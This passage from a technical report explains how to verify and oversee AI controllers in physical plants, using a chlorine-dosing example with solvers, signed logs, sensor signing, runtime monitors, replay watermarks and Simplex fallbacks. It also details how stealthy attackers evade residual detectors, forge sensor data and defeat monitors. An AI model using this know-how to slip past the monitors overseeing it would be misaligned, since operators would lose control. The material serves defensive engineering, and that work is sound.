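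The translation into the solver's language can also go wrong. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) uses the example of a guideline that calls for urgent treatment of severe high blood pressure in pregnancy if either of the two blood pressure numbers is too high. The research team encoded the guideline once correctly and once with "and" in place of "or". For the faulty version, the solver returned a patient with one dangerous number who would be left untreated. It found the error only because the team had separately stated the safety property correctly. If the property had contained the same mistake, the solver would have approved the faulty version.

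This risk is greater if a language model writes the constraints. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024) warns that such constraints may be subtly inaccurate, and suggests generating test cases to compare the code with the intended behaviour. Language models have improved considerably since then, but a rule can still be ambiguous in the original English. For example, "no more than 0.20 a second" could apply to any two successive records or to an average over a minute.

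A solver is no better than a signature at detecting a false sensor reading. The guarantee also depends on the solver reaching an answer. For some kinds of constraint, such as those that multiply unknown whole numbers, no method works in every case, so a plant needs a policy for when the solver returns "unknown". The safe choice is to treat that result as a failed check.

### Solvers, random tests and AI judges

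*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* compares a solver with other ways of finding rule violations. The team at Waymark, which provides services to Medicaid patients, built a benchmark called CIV-Bench. It has 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property, and 612 of the sets violate theirs. Some violations happen within one appointment, such as when a later rule permits a drug that an earlier one forbade. Others develop over several appointments, such as when a system closes a patient's request for help that nobody has dealt with.

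| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random tests did worst when many conditions had to be met at once. If a violation occurs only when 12 yes-or-no conditions are all met, one random input in 4,096 triggers it, and 1,000 tests will miss it about 78 per cent of the time. Three physicians had similar trouble with a sample of 30 rule sets. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations, but only one of the four that depended on six conditions.

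The larger AI model found everything that the solver did. The team had expected the solver to detect more, but the results don't support a claim that solvers catch more violations than the best AI judges. The team argues that the difference is in the evidence. An "unsat" result from the solver covers every possible input, while the AI model's record of 612 out of 612 doesn't guarantee that it will be right about the next rule set. That difference matters to a regulator who has to defend a finding in court.

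The study didn't run any commercial guardrail products. Its AI judges probably scored better than a guardrail would, because they received the complete rules in a clean format, whereas a guardrail usually filters conversation. The benchmark also favours exact methods. The team established the right answers by enumerating every input or searching every reachable state, so a simple exhaustive program could have matched Z3. A solver has a clearer advantage with quantities such as chlorine level and flow, which can take too many values to list.

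During the study, the team found that its verifier had briefly reported a solver timeout as "holds". The team fixed the error, but a log full of such verdicts would have looked like proof of safety.

### Evidence for "unsat"

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by dividing 1,580 by 392. An "unsat" answer supplies no values to try, so accepting it means trusting a large, complicated program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes cases in which this trust was misplaced. In one, Z3 had to find a set *B* of numbers chosen from 0, 1, 2 and 3 that included 0, such that combining *B* with itself gave a set of four numbers. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} is an obvious solution, but Z3 answered "unsat".

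The solver can avoid the need for trust by supplying a certificate, a list of small steps that lead from the constraints to a contradiction. For record 48213, the relevant constraints are

*F ≥ 392* and *840 > 4F*

Multiplying the first inequality by 4 gives *4F ≥ 1568*. Together with the second, this implies *840 > 1568*, which is false. A checker needs only the multipliers, 4 and 1, as evidence. It can check them using just multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a sophisticated program.

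Philipp's system extends Z3 to write such certificates. The certificates use multipliers for linear arithmetic and other kinds of steps for logic, equality and rules about every value. Two separately written checkers then examine each step. Each checker has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only genuine contradictions. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications, which define what the programs should do.

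Z3 can't yet justify every step it takes, and it marks the steps it can't justify as holes. The checker traces back from the final contradiction to find the steps that led to it. If any of those steps is a hole, the checker rejects the certificate, because a hole always fails its check. Holes elsewhere don't affect the result. An incomplete certificate can therefore leave the plant without a usable answer, but it can't make the checker accept a false one.

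In one test, the system certified all 3,726 queries from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate chain with a single checker handled the other 16. Certifying the queries and checking that they matched their intended meaning in Verus took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus's own run. These results don't show how well the system would do elsewhere, because the programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, and the parsers accept only the part of the solver language that Verus uses.

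The project's history is a good argument for outside review. One specification needed six reviews, and four of them found faults that the agents' tests had missed. In one case, two trusted programs read the same specially constructed name differently, so the system certified a false claim. Philipp also found errors in three existing proof checkers, one of which accepted a "proof" with no supporting steps.

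Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier constraints, so it refuted a different set of constraints from the one it was given. The proof was valid for that set, and Philipp's checker for proofs in that format accepted it. At the water plant, a certificate for yesterday's flow or for a maximum of 7 mg/L would likewise be valid but irrelevant. A checker has to reconstruct the problem from the plant's own rules and records, then confirm that the certificate applies to that problem.

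### Certificates of validity

Anyone who holds a certificate written by Z3 can read it, including the values inside. A delivery company might want to prove that its robot stayed out of forbidden areas without revealing its route. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes short cryptographic proofs that an action satisfies a formal policy. These proofs can keep some of the data private and, unlike proofs of inference, don't depend on which model chose the action.

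The method turns logic into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| *s = t* | *(s − t)²* |
| *A* and *B* | *A + B* |
| *A* or *B* | *A × B* |
| A value is within its range | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't |

Rule 3 can be rewritten as "the flow is at least 50, or the dose is zero". The check squares the dose, in hundredths of a milligram per litre, and multiplies it by 0 if the flow is at least 50 or by 1 if it is lower. For a dose of 2.10 milligrams per litre at a flow of 400, the result is 0 × 210² = 0, so the rule holds. At a flow of 40, the result is 1 × 210² = 44,100, so the rule fails. The results for all three rules add up to zero only if the controller obeyed them all.

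The certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data, the approved verification key and the settings of the proof system, and it contains the proof itself. The proof establishes that some private values *w* exist for which

*R(public data, w) = 0*

where *R* is the policy in arithmetic form. The word "exist" leaves an opening for a dishonest operator. If the flow is private, the operator can use 400 in the proof when the meter reported 40, because suitable values do exist. To prevent this, the public data should include a commitment to the reading that the meter made and signed at the time.

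Gabbay sets out the mathematics and a development plan, not a working system. It is still an open question what resources producing the proofs would take and how to test the program that translates policies into arithmetic. Gabbay also says that a certificate can't prove that the policy was the right one.

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026), Avni, Dolev and colleagues implement a related idea, "proof-carrying output", for tax calculations, recommendations and the behaviour of autonomous vehicles. An authority publishes a rule, the AI system supplies an output with a proof of compliance, and an independent program checks the proof. Before anyone acts on the output, the user commits the query, rule, output, proof, time and the checking program's version to an append-only ledger. The proof stays secret until an audit. The design excludes free-form text and relies on other methods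 to check that inputs are authentic and rules are correct.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules concern a series of decisions. The plant might require an alarm within five seconds of any failed rule check. In the temporal logic used for VRASED, the rule is

*G: { fail → F<sub>≤5</sub> alarm }*

where *F<sub>≤5</sub>* means "at some moment in the next five seconds". A runtime monitor, a program that checks events as they happen, can enforce this with a counter. The counter starts when a check fails and stops when an alarm appears. If it reaches five first, the monitor reports a violation. For the dose at 13:23:33, the deadline is 13:23:38. The monitor needs only the counter, however long the log is, but the log must include alarms as well as doses.

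The rule needs a deadline because if it only required an alarm "eventually", no finite log could violate it. The alarm might still come after the log ends. Even the five-second rule is undecided if the log ends two seconds after a failed check with no alarm, so an employee might shorten the log to keep a violation from being detected.

An intruder may try to disable a monitor or change its verdicts. Abela and colleagues describe RV-TEE, a system that combines runtime monitoring with a hardware security module. The monitor runs on the ordinary computer outside that module. One of the two kinds of intruder they consider has got malicious software onto the computer but lacks administrator rights. To keep that software away from the monitor, Abela and colleagues run the monitor and the monitored program in separate containers, which restrict what each process can see and change. They avoided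 Docker, the best-known container software, because its extra features give attackers more to exploit.

In tests with a chat program, adding the monitoring code inside a container increased running time by about 0.02 per cent. The tests included artificial pauses to imitate a person typing, so the program spent much of its time waiting. A busy control loop could slow down more.

The other intruder has full control of the computer, including the monitor, but can't get secrets out of the hardware module. Containers don't help against this intruder, so the aim is to make changes to the log detectable. Before the system starts, the module generates a long string of random data to use as a key, and an investigator keeps a copy elsewhere. For every event or verdict, the module uses the next piece of the string to compute a message authentication code (MAC), then overwrites that piece. The MAC covers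 the entry, its length and its position in both the log and the string. An intruder can't recompute old MACs because the pieces used to compute them no longer exist in the module.

This is another form of forward integrity that uses a supply of random data instead of an evolving key. The supply eventually runs out. At 32 bytes per record, the chlorine log would use about 2.8 megabytes a day. Abela and colleagues point to a later version that needs less memory. After the takeover, the intruder can make the monitor report "pass" for everything, and the module will authenticate each false verdict.

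By 2023, Abela and colleagues had connected a monitor to software for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for programming robots, but were still building the secured version. They note that any program on the network can read or send messages in the original ROS, so a monitor may receive forged events unless something else authenticates them.

### One signature over rules, inputs and verdict

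Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a verdict, and a solver can show that the verdict follows from certain rules and values. To connect the two, the recorder puts everything that the check used under one signature:

*σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(enc(i, H(rules), inputs, dose, verdict, H(certificate)))*

Here *i* is the sequence number, and the inputs include the previous dose, which rule 2 needs. If the signature leaves out one of the three main parts, some changes go undetected even though a checker can repeat the calculation:

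| Left out of the signature | What can go undetected |
|---|---|
| Rules | Someone raised the maximum to 7.00 before the dose of 6.10 and restored it afterwards. The record contains a genuine "pass", and the regulator can't tell a changed rule from a software fault. |
| Inputs and dose | The employee changes 6.10 to 4.05. The signed verdict is still "fail", and a recheck agrees, but a serious overdose now looks trivial. |
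| Verdict | The check timed out or never ran, and the employee fills in the correct answers later. A recheck agrees with all of them. |

If the three parts were signed separately, the employee could take the signed "pass" from record 48212 and attach it to record 48213, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature that covers the sequence number prevents this.

The regulator also needs its own list of approved rule hashes. Otherwise the operator could set the maximum at 7.00 from the first day and produce a log whose rules, inputs and verdicts all agree. When the engineers change a rule for a good reason, such as exempting low-flow shutdowns, the regulator has to add the new hash and the time it takes effect.

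The plant should also keep every version of the rule file, which is small (three rules take up less than a kilobyte). Running a 2026 version of Z3 in 2046 may be harder. This is another reason to store certificates, because a small checker is much easier to preserve or rewrite than a solver.

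## Checking the record against the physical world

Every check so far has taken the recorded readings as given. That leaves a gap, which follows from three premises:

1. A valid signature ties a reading to a key but doesn't show that the reading is true.
2. The recorder never touches the water. It receives a number from the chlorine probe's electronics.
3. That number can be wrong because the probe is faulty, because someone changed the number on its way to the recorder, or because someone changed the water around the probe.

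A perfectly protected log can still be false from the first record to the last if the readings were false before they were logged. Engineers can reduce this risk by signing each reading closer to what it measures, or by comparing it with physical evidence that the attacker hasn't also falsified.

### False data with genuine authentication

The robot-arm experiment by Shen and colleagues illustrates the gap. The arm ran ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, with a security extension that authenticates and encrypts messages between programs. The attackers' software arrived inside a third-party package, had only ordinary user rights and no keys, and left the official ROS 2 files unchanged. It altered messages before they reached the security extension, which then authenticated and encrypted the false messages like any others.

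While the attackers steered the real arm, they ran a simulated arm that carried out the assigned task, and they replaced the real joint positions, speeds and forces with its data. The team ran the task 100 times with the security extension and 100 times without it. In all 200 runs, the real arm did something unauthorised while the operator's screen showed normal work. The substitution delayed messages by less than 3 milliseconds, and the arm sent one only every 33 milliseconds.

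The team then tried four statistical checks on the false data, with 100 attacks against each:

| What the check looked for | Attacks it missed |
|---|---|
| Values outside the arm's normal range | 98% |
| Speeds that don't match the changes in position | 100% |
| Joints that don't tremble together as real ones do | 95% |
| Patterns over time that differ from the real arm's | 87% |

At these rates, the four checks together would have caught between 13 and 20 per cent of the attacks, depending on how often they caught the same ones. The checks did better when the attackers sent the simulator's output without adding realistic tremors. The range check still missed 97 per cent of these attacks, but each of the others missed 13 per cent or fewer.

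All four checks relied on data that the attackers could rewrite, and the study assumed that the checker had no independent sensor. A camera on the wall with its own network connection could have shown what the arm was doing. Shen and colleagues recommend that trusted hardware at the sensor sign each reading together with a counter, so that software handling the data later can't forge a reading or reuse an old one.

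### Signing inside the sensor

In most devices, the sensor sends its data across a circuit board to another chip, and an attacker who can reach the board can inject false data in between. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation to link a physical process*, removed that connection by building the sensor, a hashing unit and a signing unit on one chip. For each block of data, the chip computes

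*h<sub>n</sub> = H(data<sub>n</sub> ‖ h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ flag<sub>n</sub>)*

and signs the result. The flag marks the first block after a reset. For that block, the chip uses a recent value from a public blockchain in place of the previous hash, which proves that the block was not finished before that value existed. Publishing the signature on the blockchain sets the latest possible time for the recording.

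The prototype measures about 3 by 3.8 millimetres and records voltages at a million bits a second. The team used it to record the electrical activity of heart muscle cells in a dish. The device signed two consecutive 10.24-second blocks of data, and the blockchain entries showed that the recording was made between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021. Each signature took less than half a second to compute and didn't delay the data. A chlorine controller could likewise use a reading at once and check the signature afterwards, but a false reading might then affect a dose or two before the check failed.

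Twenty seconds of signed data show that the chip works, but they don't show that it would withstand an attack. The prototype can't generate its own keys, so its designers know them and could sign invented data. It also has no protection against reverse engineering and uses 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short for a new system. Cardes and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe how a commercial version could remove them.

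Some attacks would still work against sensors that sign their own readings. An attacker with a cleanroom might separate the layers of a stacked image sensor and feed false analogue signals into thousands of microscopic connections. Changing what the sensor measures is far easier. An employee could put the plant's chlorine probe in a bucket of water containing 0.80 mg/L of chlorine, and the probe would correctly measure and sign that level.

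An attacker can try to fool a camera by using it to photograph a screen. Cardes and colleagues expect modern image sensors to capture enough detail to reveal this. Sony's software instead checks depth data from the camera to tell whether the lens was pointing at a flat picture or a three-dimensional scene, according to Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus*. Cardes and colleagues also suggest combining signed data from several kinds of sensor, because an attacker would have to falsify all of it consistently.

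### The camera that signed someone else's picture

Nikon's Z6III camera shows what can happen when the signature comes too late. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let the camera sign its pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording an image's origin and edits. Nikon (2025) said users would be able to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his test. He photographed some text with a second Z6III without the signing function, then moved its memory card to the camera that had it. There he used the multiple-exposure mode to combine the stored picture with a black frame shot with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and an online verification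 tool accepted it. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Horshack pointed out that he never broke the cryptography. The camera signed whatever its image-processing software produced, and that software accepted files from outside. If the image sensor had signed its own data, the signature would have covered only the black frame. But photographers would then have to keep the signed sensor data alongside each finished picture, because a camera processes an image heavily after it leaves the sensor.

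Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told even honest photographers that they could no longer use the credentials on their images as proof. Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could keep signing, and the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his images failed verification. A regulator's log checker should therefore always check for revoked sensor keys.

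### Predicting the next reading

A chlorine probe has no depth data, but its readings have to be consistent with the physics of the plant. The anomaly detectors described earlier rely on this.

Let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the chlorine level in second *k*, measured as the difference from its normal value of 0.80 mg/L, and let *u<sub>k</sub>* be the dose's difference from 2.10 mg/L. An invented but plausible model of the plant is

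*x<sub>k+1</sub> = 0.5x<sub>k</sub> + 0.3u<sub>k</sub> + w<sub>k</sub>*

Half of any difference carries over to the next second, and each extra 1 mg/L of dose adds 0.3 mg/L. If that extra 1 mg/L continues, the chlorine settles 0.60 mg/L higher, as in the earlier covert attack example. The last term, *w<sub>k</sub>*, is a random disturbance that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.01 mg/L. The controller is the small model from the section on zero-knowledge proofs, which in these units becomes *u<sub>k</sub> = −1.25x<sub>k</sub>*. We assume that a probe is exact unless someone has tampered with it, which keeps the algebra short.

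The detector receives a reading *y<sub>k</sub>*, which may be false. It computes the residual, the difference between the next reading and the prediction:

*r<sub>k+1</sub> = y<sub>k+1</sub> − (0.5y<sub>k</sub> + 0.3u<sub>k</sub>)*

It then squares the residual and divides by the normal variance:

*g<sub>k+1</sub> = r<sub>k+1</sub>² / σ²*

If nobody is interfering, the residual equals the disturbance *w<sub>k</sub>*, and *g* averages 1. When the chlorine and dose are both normal, the prediction is 0.80 mg/L. A reading of 0.81 then gives *g* = 1, and a reading of 0.85 gives *g* = 25.

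The engineers could sound an alarm whenever *g* exceeds 9, but ordinary disturbances would trigger it 0.27 per cent of the time, or about 233 times a day. They would do better to average *g* over each minute and sound the alarm if the average exceeds 2, which gives about one false alarm every 100 days.

### Exposing a replay with a secret signal

This test does not detect a replay. If an attacker feeds the system readings from an hour ago, the controller responds with the same doses it gave then, so the prediction fits the old readings as well as it did the first time. The residual is the old disturbance, and *g* still averages 1. There may be a small jump when the replay begins, but an attacker can wait until the old and new readings are close.

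*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that a test comparing sensor data with the detector's own calculations can expose a long replay if small mismatches between the replayed data and those calculations grow over time. In most well-behaved control systems, the mismatches fade and the test is useless.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, which is to add a secret random signal to the command and see whether the plant responds to it. Engineers call the signal a physical watermark. Mo and Sinopoli's version uses bell-curve noise, but a coin flip is easier to follow. Each second, the controller secretly adds or subtracts 0.04 mg/L:

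*u<sub>k</sub> = −1.25y<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub>*, where *e<sub>k</sub>* is +0.04 or −0.04

The detector knows each flip and includes it in the prediction, so *g* still averages 1 for genuine readings. Replayed readings contain the plant's response to the old flips, *e′*, while the prediction uses the new ones. The residual becomes

*r = w′ + 0.3(e′ − e)*

where *w′* is the old disturbance. Half the time, the old and new flips agree. The rest of the time they differ by 0.08, which shifts the residual by 0.024 mg/L, or 2.4 standard deviations. The average of *g* during a replay is therefore 1 + ½ × 2.4² = 3.88, well above the threshold of 2.

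The table compares this watermark with a weaker one and with none. The last column shows the control cost relative to a plant without a watermark. Control cost here is the average squared difference between the chlorine level and 0.80 mg/L.

| Watermark | Average *g* during a replay | Chance of an alarm for each replayed minute | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.0007% | 1.00 |
| ±0.02 mg/L | 1.72 | About 17% | 1.36 |
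| ±0.04 mg/L | 3.88 | Over 99.9% | 2.44 |

The false-alarm rate is the same in all three cases. These figures depend on an exact probe and a perfect model of the plant, so a real detector would do worse.

At a cost of 2.44, the chlorine level's standard deviation rises only from 0.010 to 0.016 mg/L, which nobody drinking the water would notice. In a robot, however, constant small jolts could wear out the joints or spoil the work. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) describe their countermeasures as giving up control performance for a better chance of detection. The plant's rules also limit the watermark. A watermark of ±0.08 mg/L would sometimes change the dose by more than the permitted 0.20 mg/L in a second.

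As with any random input, the recorder has to store each flip, or a regulator couldn't rerun the model or repeat the residual test.

This kind of watermark might have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop of old values, if the detector had run somewhere the malware didn't control. It is less useful against an attacker who can read the commands and knows how the plant responds to them, because that attacker can calculate the effect of each new flip and add it to the replayed readings. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro) shows that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against attackers who infer the process model.

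### Comparing instruments with one another

Extra instruments make falsification harder. If the plant has two chlorine probes and their readings differ, a checker knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the checker can reject a reading that differs from the two that match. The benefit is much smaller if all three probes send their readings through one cable or one computer, since an attacker there can change them all.

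Instruments that measure different things can also check each other if physics links their readings. A relationship that must always hold is called an invariant. If the dosed water runs into a storage tank, for example, then

*change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area*

Suppose the log for a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres shows 400 litres a second flowing in and 350 flowing out. The level should then rise by 15 centimetres in ten minutes. If an attacker has made the inflow meter read double, only 200 litres a second are actually flowing in. The pump still delivers 840 milligrams of chlorine a second, enough to dose 400 litres a second at 2.10 mg/L, so the water receives 4.20 mg/L. The chlorine log could look normal if the attacker also falsified the probe, but the tank level would fall by 45 centimetres in those ten minutes instead of rising by 15.

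Another invariant is that the chlorine supply should lose weight at the rate implied by the recorded dose. In the earlier covert attack, the controller commanded 2.10 mg/L but the pump delivered 4.10 mg/L. At a flow of 400 litres a second, the recorded dose would use about 3.0 kilograms of chlorine an hour, while the actual dose used about 5.9. A scale under the chlorine store would reveal the attack within an hour, provided that the attacker couldn't also change the scale's readings.

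An attacker can defeat the tank check by falsifying two instruments. If the inflow and outflow meters both read 200 litres a second too high, the difference between them is still correct and the level changes as expected. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) analyses this problem for sensors that count people in streets, where the conservation law is that pedestrians don't vanish between one counter and the next. Each device the attacker takes over adds one independent way to falsify the data, and the conservation law rules out at most as many of these as it has independent equations. Adding meters to a network the attacker already controls therefore helps much less than adding one scale that a technician reads in person.

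Some researchers build the defence around a few instruments they assume are secure. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses a protected subset of the sensors to expose attacks that the ordinary detector would miss. It assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold.

### How much harm a hidden attacker can do

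An attacker who knows the process model and controls enough channels can keep every residual below the threshold. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) states that some stealthy attacks will evade the detector it studies however engineers tune it, so it calculates how far such attacks could push the system. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) likewise measures an attack's success by the harm it can do while undetected.

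For the chlorine probe, an attacker can do little harm, because the detector limits the error added each second and half of any existing error disappears in the next second. Suppose the attacker can read the doses and set the probe's readings to any value, but can't change the doses directly. To keep the average of *g* at 2, the attacker can hold every residual at −1.41 standard deviations, or −0.014 mg/L. The false reading then settles 0.016 mg/L below normal, the controller raises the dose by 0.020, and the true chlorine level ends up 0.012 mg/L too high. A short burst could push it further, but by less than 0.1 mg/L.

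Errors in a tank level add up over time. If the inflow meter can be wrong by 2 per cent, or 8 litres a second, the detector has to accept a mismatch of 2.4 millimetres a minute in the level. An attacker can stay within that allowance by making the level sensor under-read by an extra millimetre each minute. A controller set to keep the level steady lets in more water to compensate, and after ten hours the tank is 60 centimetres fuller than the log shows.

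Vehicles have a similar weakness, since a car that has drifted sideways doesn't return to its lane by itself. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that an attacker without a model of the process can still move a vehicle's true state away from the reported one while the alarm rate stays normal.

Detectors that take past readings into account can reduce the harm. A common type, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals after subtracting a fixed allowance from each, so a small error that is always in the same direction eventually triggers an alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) compares such detectors with one that uses a single reading at a time, and measures their advantage in simulations of a chemical reactor. For the tank, though, the allowance still has to cover a flow meter that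 always reads 2 per cent too high, so the attacker's one millimetre a minute could go undetected.

Many detectors estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows that a stealthy attack may drive this estimate further and further from the truth while the residual stays within its limits. Its proposed detector avoids this only if the sensors the attacker can't reach provide enough information to keep the estimate stable. Engineers can test for this before an attack by removing each vulnerable sensor from the plant model and checking what they can still estimate from the rest. In the storage tank, a single float switch on its own wire would stop the slow drift before the tank overflowed.

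Only physical limits constrain a covert attack, because no residual test does. If the chlorine pump can't deliver more than 1,600 milligrams a second, no command can raise the dose above 4.00 mg/L at a flow of 400 litres a second. At half that flow, the dose could reach 8.00 mg/L.

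## Responding to a failed check and assigning responsibility

A break in the hash chain at record 48213 doesn't identify who changed the record or show that the dose was wrong. A failed rule check does show that the dose broke the plant's rules, but the cause could be an attack, a software fault or readings unlike those the model was trained on. The right response depends on which check failed and how long the plant can wait.

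### Bad commands and damaged logs

A command for 6.10 mg/L starts doing harm as soon as the pump carries it out, so the plant has to block it within the one-second control period. Because nobody can react that fast, engineers have to choose the response in advance. A damaged log doesn't affect the water, so staff can take hours to deal with it. Rushing may make things worse, since restarting the recorder can erase an intruder's traces from its memory.

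| What fails | At once | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check on a new command | Block the command and use a fallback dose | Find out why the model produced it |
| Signature check at the pump | Ignore the command; use a fallback dose if no valid one follows | Look for a stolen key or an intruder on the network |
| Residual test on the chlorine readings | Stop relying on the probe and dose by flow alone | Test a sample of the water by hand |
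| Attestation of the controller | Take the AI model out of control | Copy the memory before restoring good software |
| Hash chain or record count | Leave the pump alone | Copy the log, compare it with the witness's head and attest the controller |

If a broken hash chain stopped the pump, an attacker who could only edit files could interrupt the water supply. A damaged log may still mean that an intruder is inside the controller, so attestation should follow soon. Li and Zhu note that isolating a compromised machine limits the damage but may reveal that the defenders have noticed, while watching the intruder in a controlled setting may show what the intruder wants. They leave ambiguous or high-impact cases to people. At the water plant, watching the intruder is defensible only if something trustworthy is already running the pump.

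### Hold the dose, shut down or switch controllers

The simplest fallback is to repeat the last dose that passed its checks. The plant must hold the dose constant, not the pump speed. If the pump kept delivering 840 milligrams a second while the flow fell from 400 to 200 litres a second, the dose would double from 2.10 to 4.20 mg/L. A fixed dose that engineers approved beforehand is safer, because an attacker may have set the last dose that passed. An attacker can raise the dose from 2.10 to 4.00 mg/L in ten seconds, in steps of at most 0.20 mg/L, without breaking any of the plant's three rules.

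Shutting down is appropriate when a machine can safely stop. If the chlorine pump stops while the water keeps flowing, 24,000 litres leave the plant undisinfected every minute. Stopping the water as well prevents this, but supply then depends on the storage tank. The tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, so if it held 4 metres of water and supplied 350 litres a second, it would be empty in 38 minutes.

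The Simplex architecture offers a longer-lasting fallback. The AI model normally runs the plant as the high-performance controller, and a monitor program switches to a much simpler controller that engineers can verify when the plant comes close to an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such protection is needed because testing and verification before deployment can't anticipate everything a system with learned components will encounter.

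The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. The states from which recovery is certain make up the controller's region of attraction. Suppose the storage tank's simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes five minutes. If the inflow starts at 400 litres a second and, in the worst case, nothing flows out, another 60,000 litres enter while the valve closes and the level rises by 30 centimetres. The monitor must therefore switch while the water is at least 30 centimetres below the rim. If the engineers can prove only that the valve closes within ten minutes, the margin doubles, and the AI controller can't use the top 60 centimetres of the tank.

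*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes an architecture intended to reduce this loss by choosing among several safe controllers as conditions change. The researchers tested it on a path-following robot, in simulation and on physical hardware, and it maintained safety when they injected faults.

Simplex also needs protection from the software it supervises. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put both controllers on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that keeps software environments isolated from each other. The neural network runs under Linux in the untrusted environment. The monitor and safe controller run in the other environment, which also handles the sensors and actuators, so an intruder who takes over Linux still can't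 command the equipment directly. A late output from the neural network can also trigger the fallback to the safe controller. The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and reports that the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural network.

Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. The monitor should therefore return control to the AI model only after conditions have been normal for some time, and the recorder should log every switch. Without this record, an investigator may attribute the simple controller's doses to the AI model.

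Simplex doesn't protect against a false reading, because both controllers may receive it. A fallback that doses by flow alone doesn't use the chlorine probe but still relies on the flow meter. If an attacker controls the cable to the pump, neither controller helps, and someone has to set the dose by hand.

### The price of false alarms

In the earlier example, the residual test on single readings gave about 233 false alarms a day. If each alarm switched the plant to its simple controller for ten minutes, and each new alarm restarted the ten minutes, the AI model would control the plant only about a fifth of the time. Averaging over a minute cut the false alarms to one every 100 days, but a slower test lets more badly dosed water through.

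Even at that low rate, staff will see about 36 false alarms for every genuine one if a real attack happens once in ten years. An alarm therefore justifies using a fallback dose and testing the water, which are both cheap and easy to reverse, but not cutting off a town's supply.

Some designs try to avoid unnecessary fallbacks by letting the two controllers cooperate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one. The paper's own design shares information between the components that interpret sensor data. Any link from the AI side to the safe side could also carry an attack, so engineers would have to show that bad information can't compromise the safe side.

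An attacker may also want the alarm to go off. If an alarm shuts down the plant, someone who can corrupt one reading can stop the water, even though they may not be able to cause an overdose. Engineers should assume that an attacker can trigger any alarm at will and ask how much harm the response would do. Falling back to a fixed dose of 2.10 mg/L does little harm for an hour or two. It would do more harm if the attacker triggered an alarm and then polluted the source, because a fixed dose doesn't rise when organic matter uses up the chlorine. A technician should therefore come with a test kit when a fallback is long or repeated.

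### soid: "what if" questions about a logged decision

After an accident, an investigator wants to know what the controller would have done in slightly different circumstances, because that can separate a reasonable decision from a reckless one. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, present a tool called soid that answers such questions with an SMT solver:

1. The investigator picks a critical moment from the log, such as the moment a car entered a junction.
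2. The logged inputs become constraints, for example *x = 1.376* for another car's position and *signal = right*.
3. The investigator loosens some of them, perhaps to *1.0 ≤ x ≤ 1.5*, and excludes the actual case.
4. The investigator names a behaviour, such as "the car moves".
5. soid runs the car's program with symbols in place of fixed numbers and collects the conditions that lead to each path through the code. The solver Z3 then answers the question.

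The answer to a "might" question is yes when at least one permitted case produces the behaviour, and the answer to a "would" question is yes when all of them do. If the answer is yes to a "might" question or no to a "would" question, soid also returns a concrete case, which can suggest the next question.

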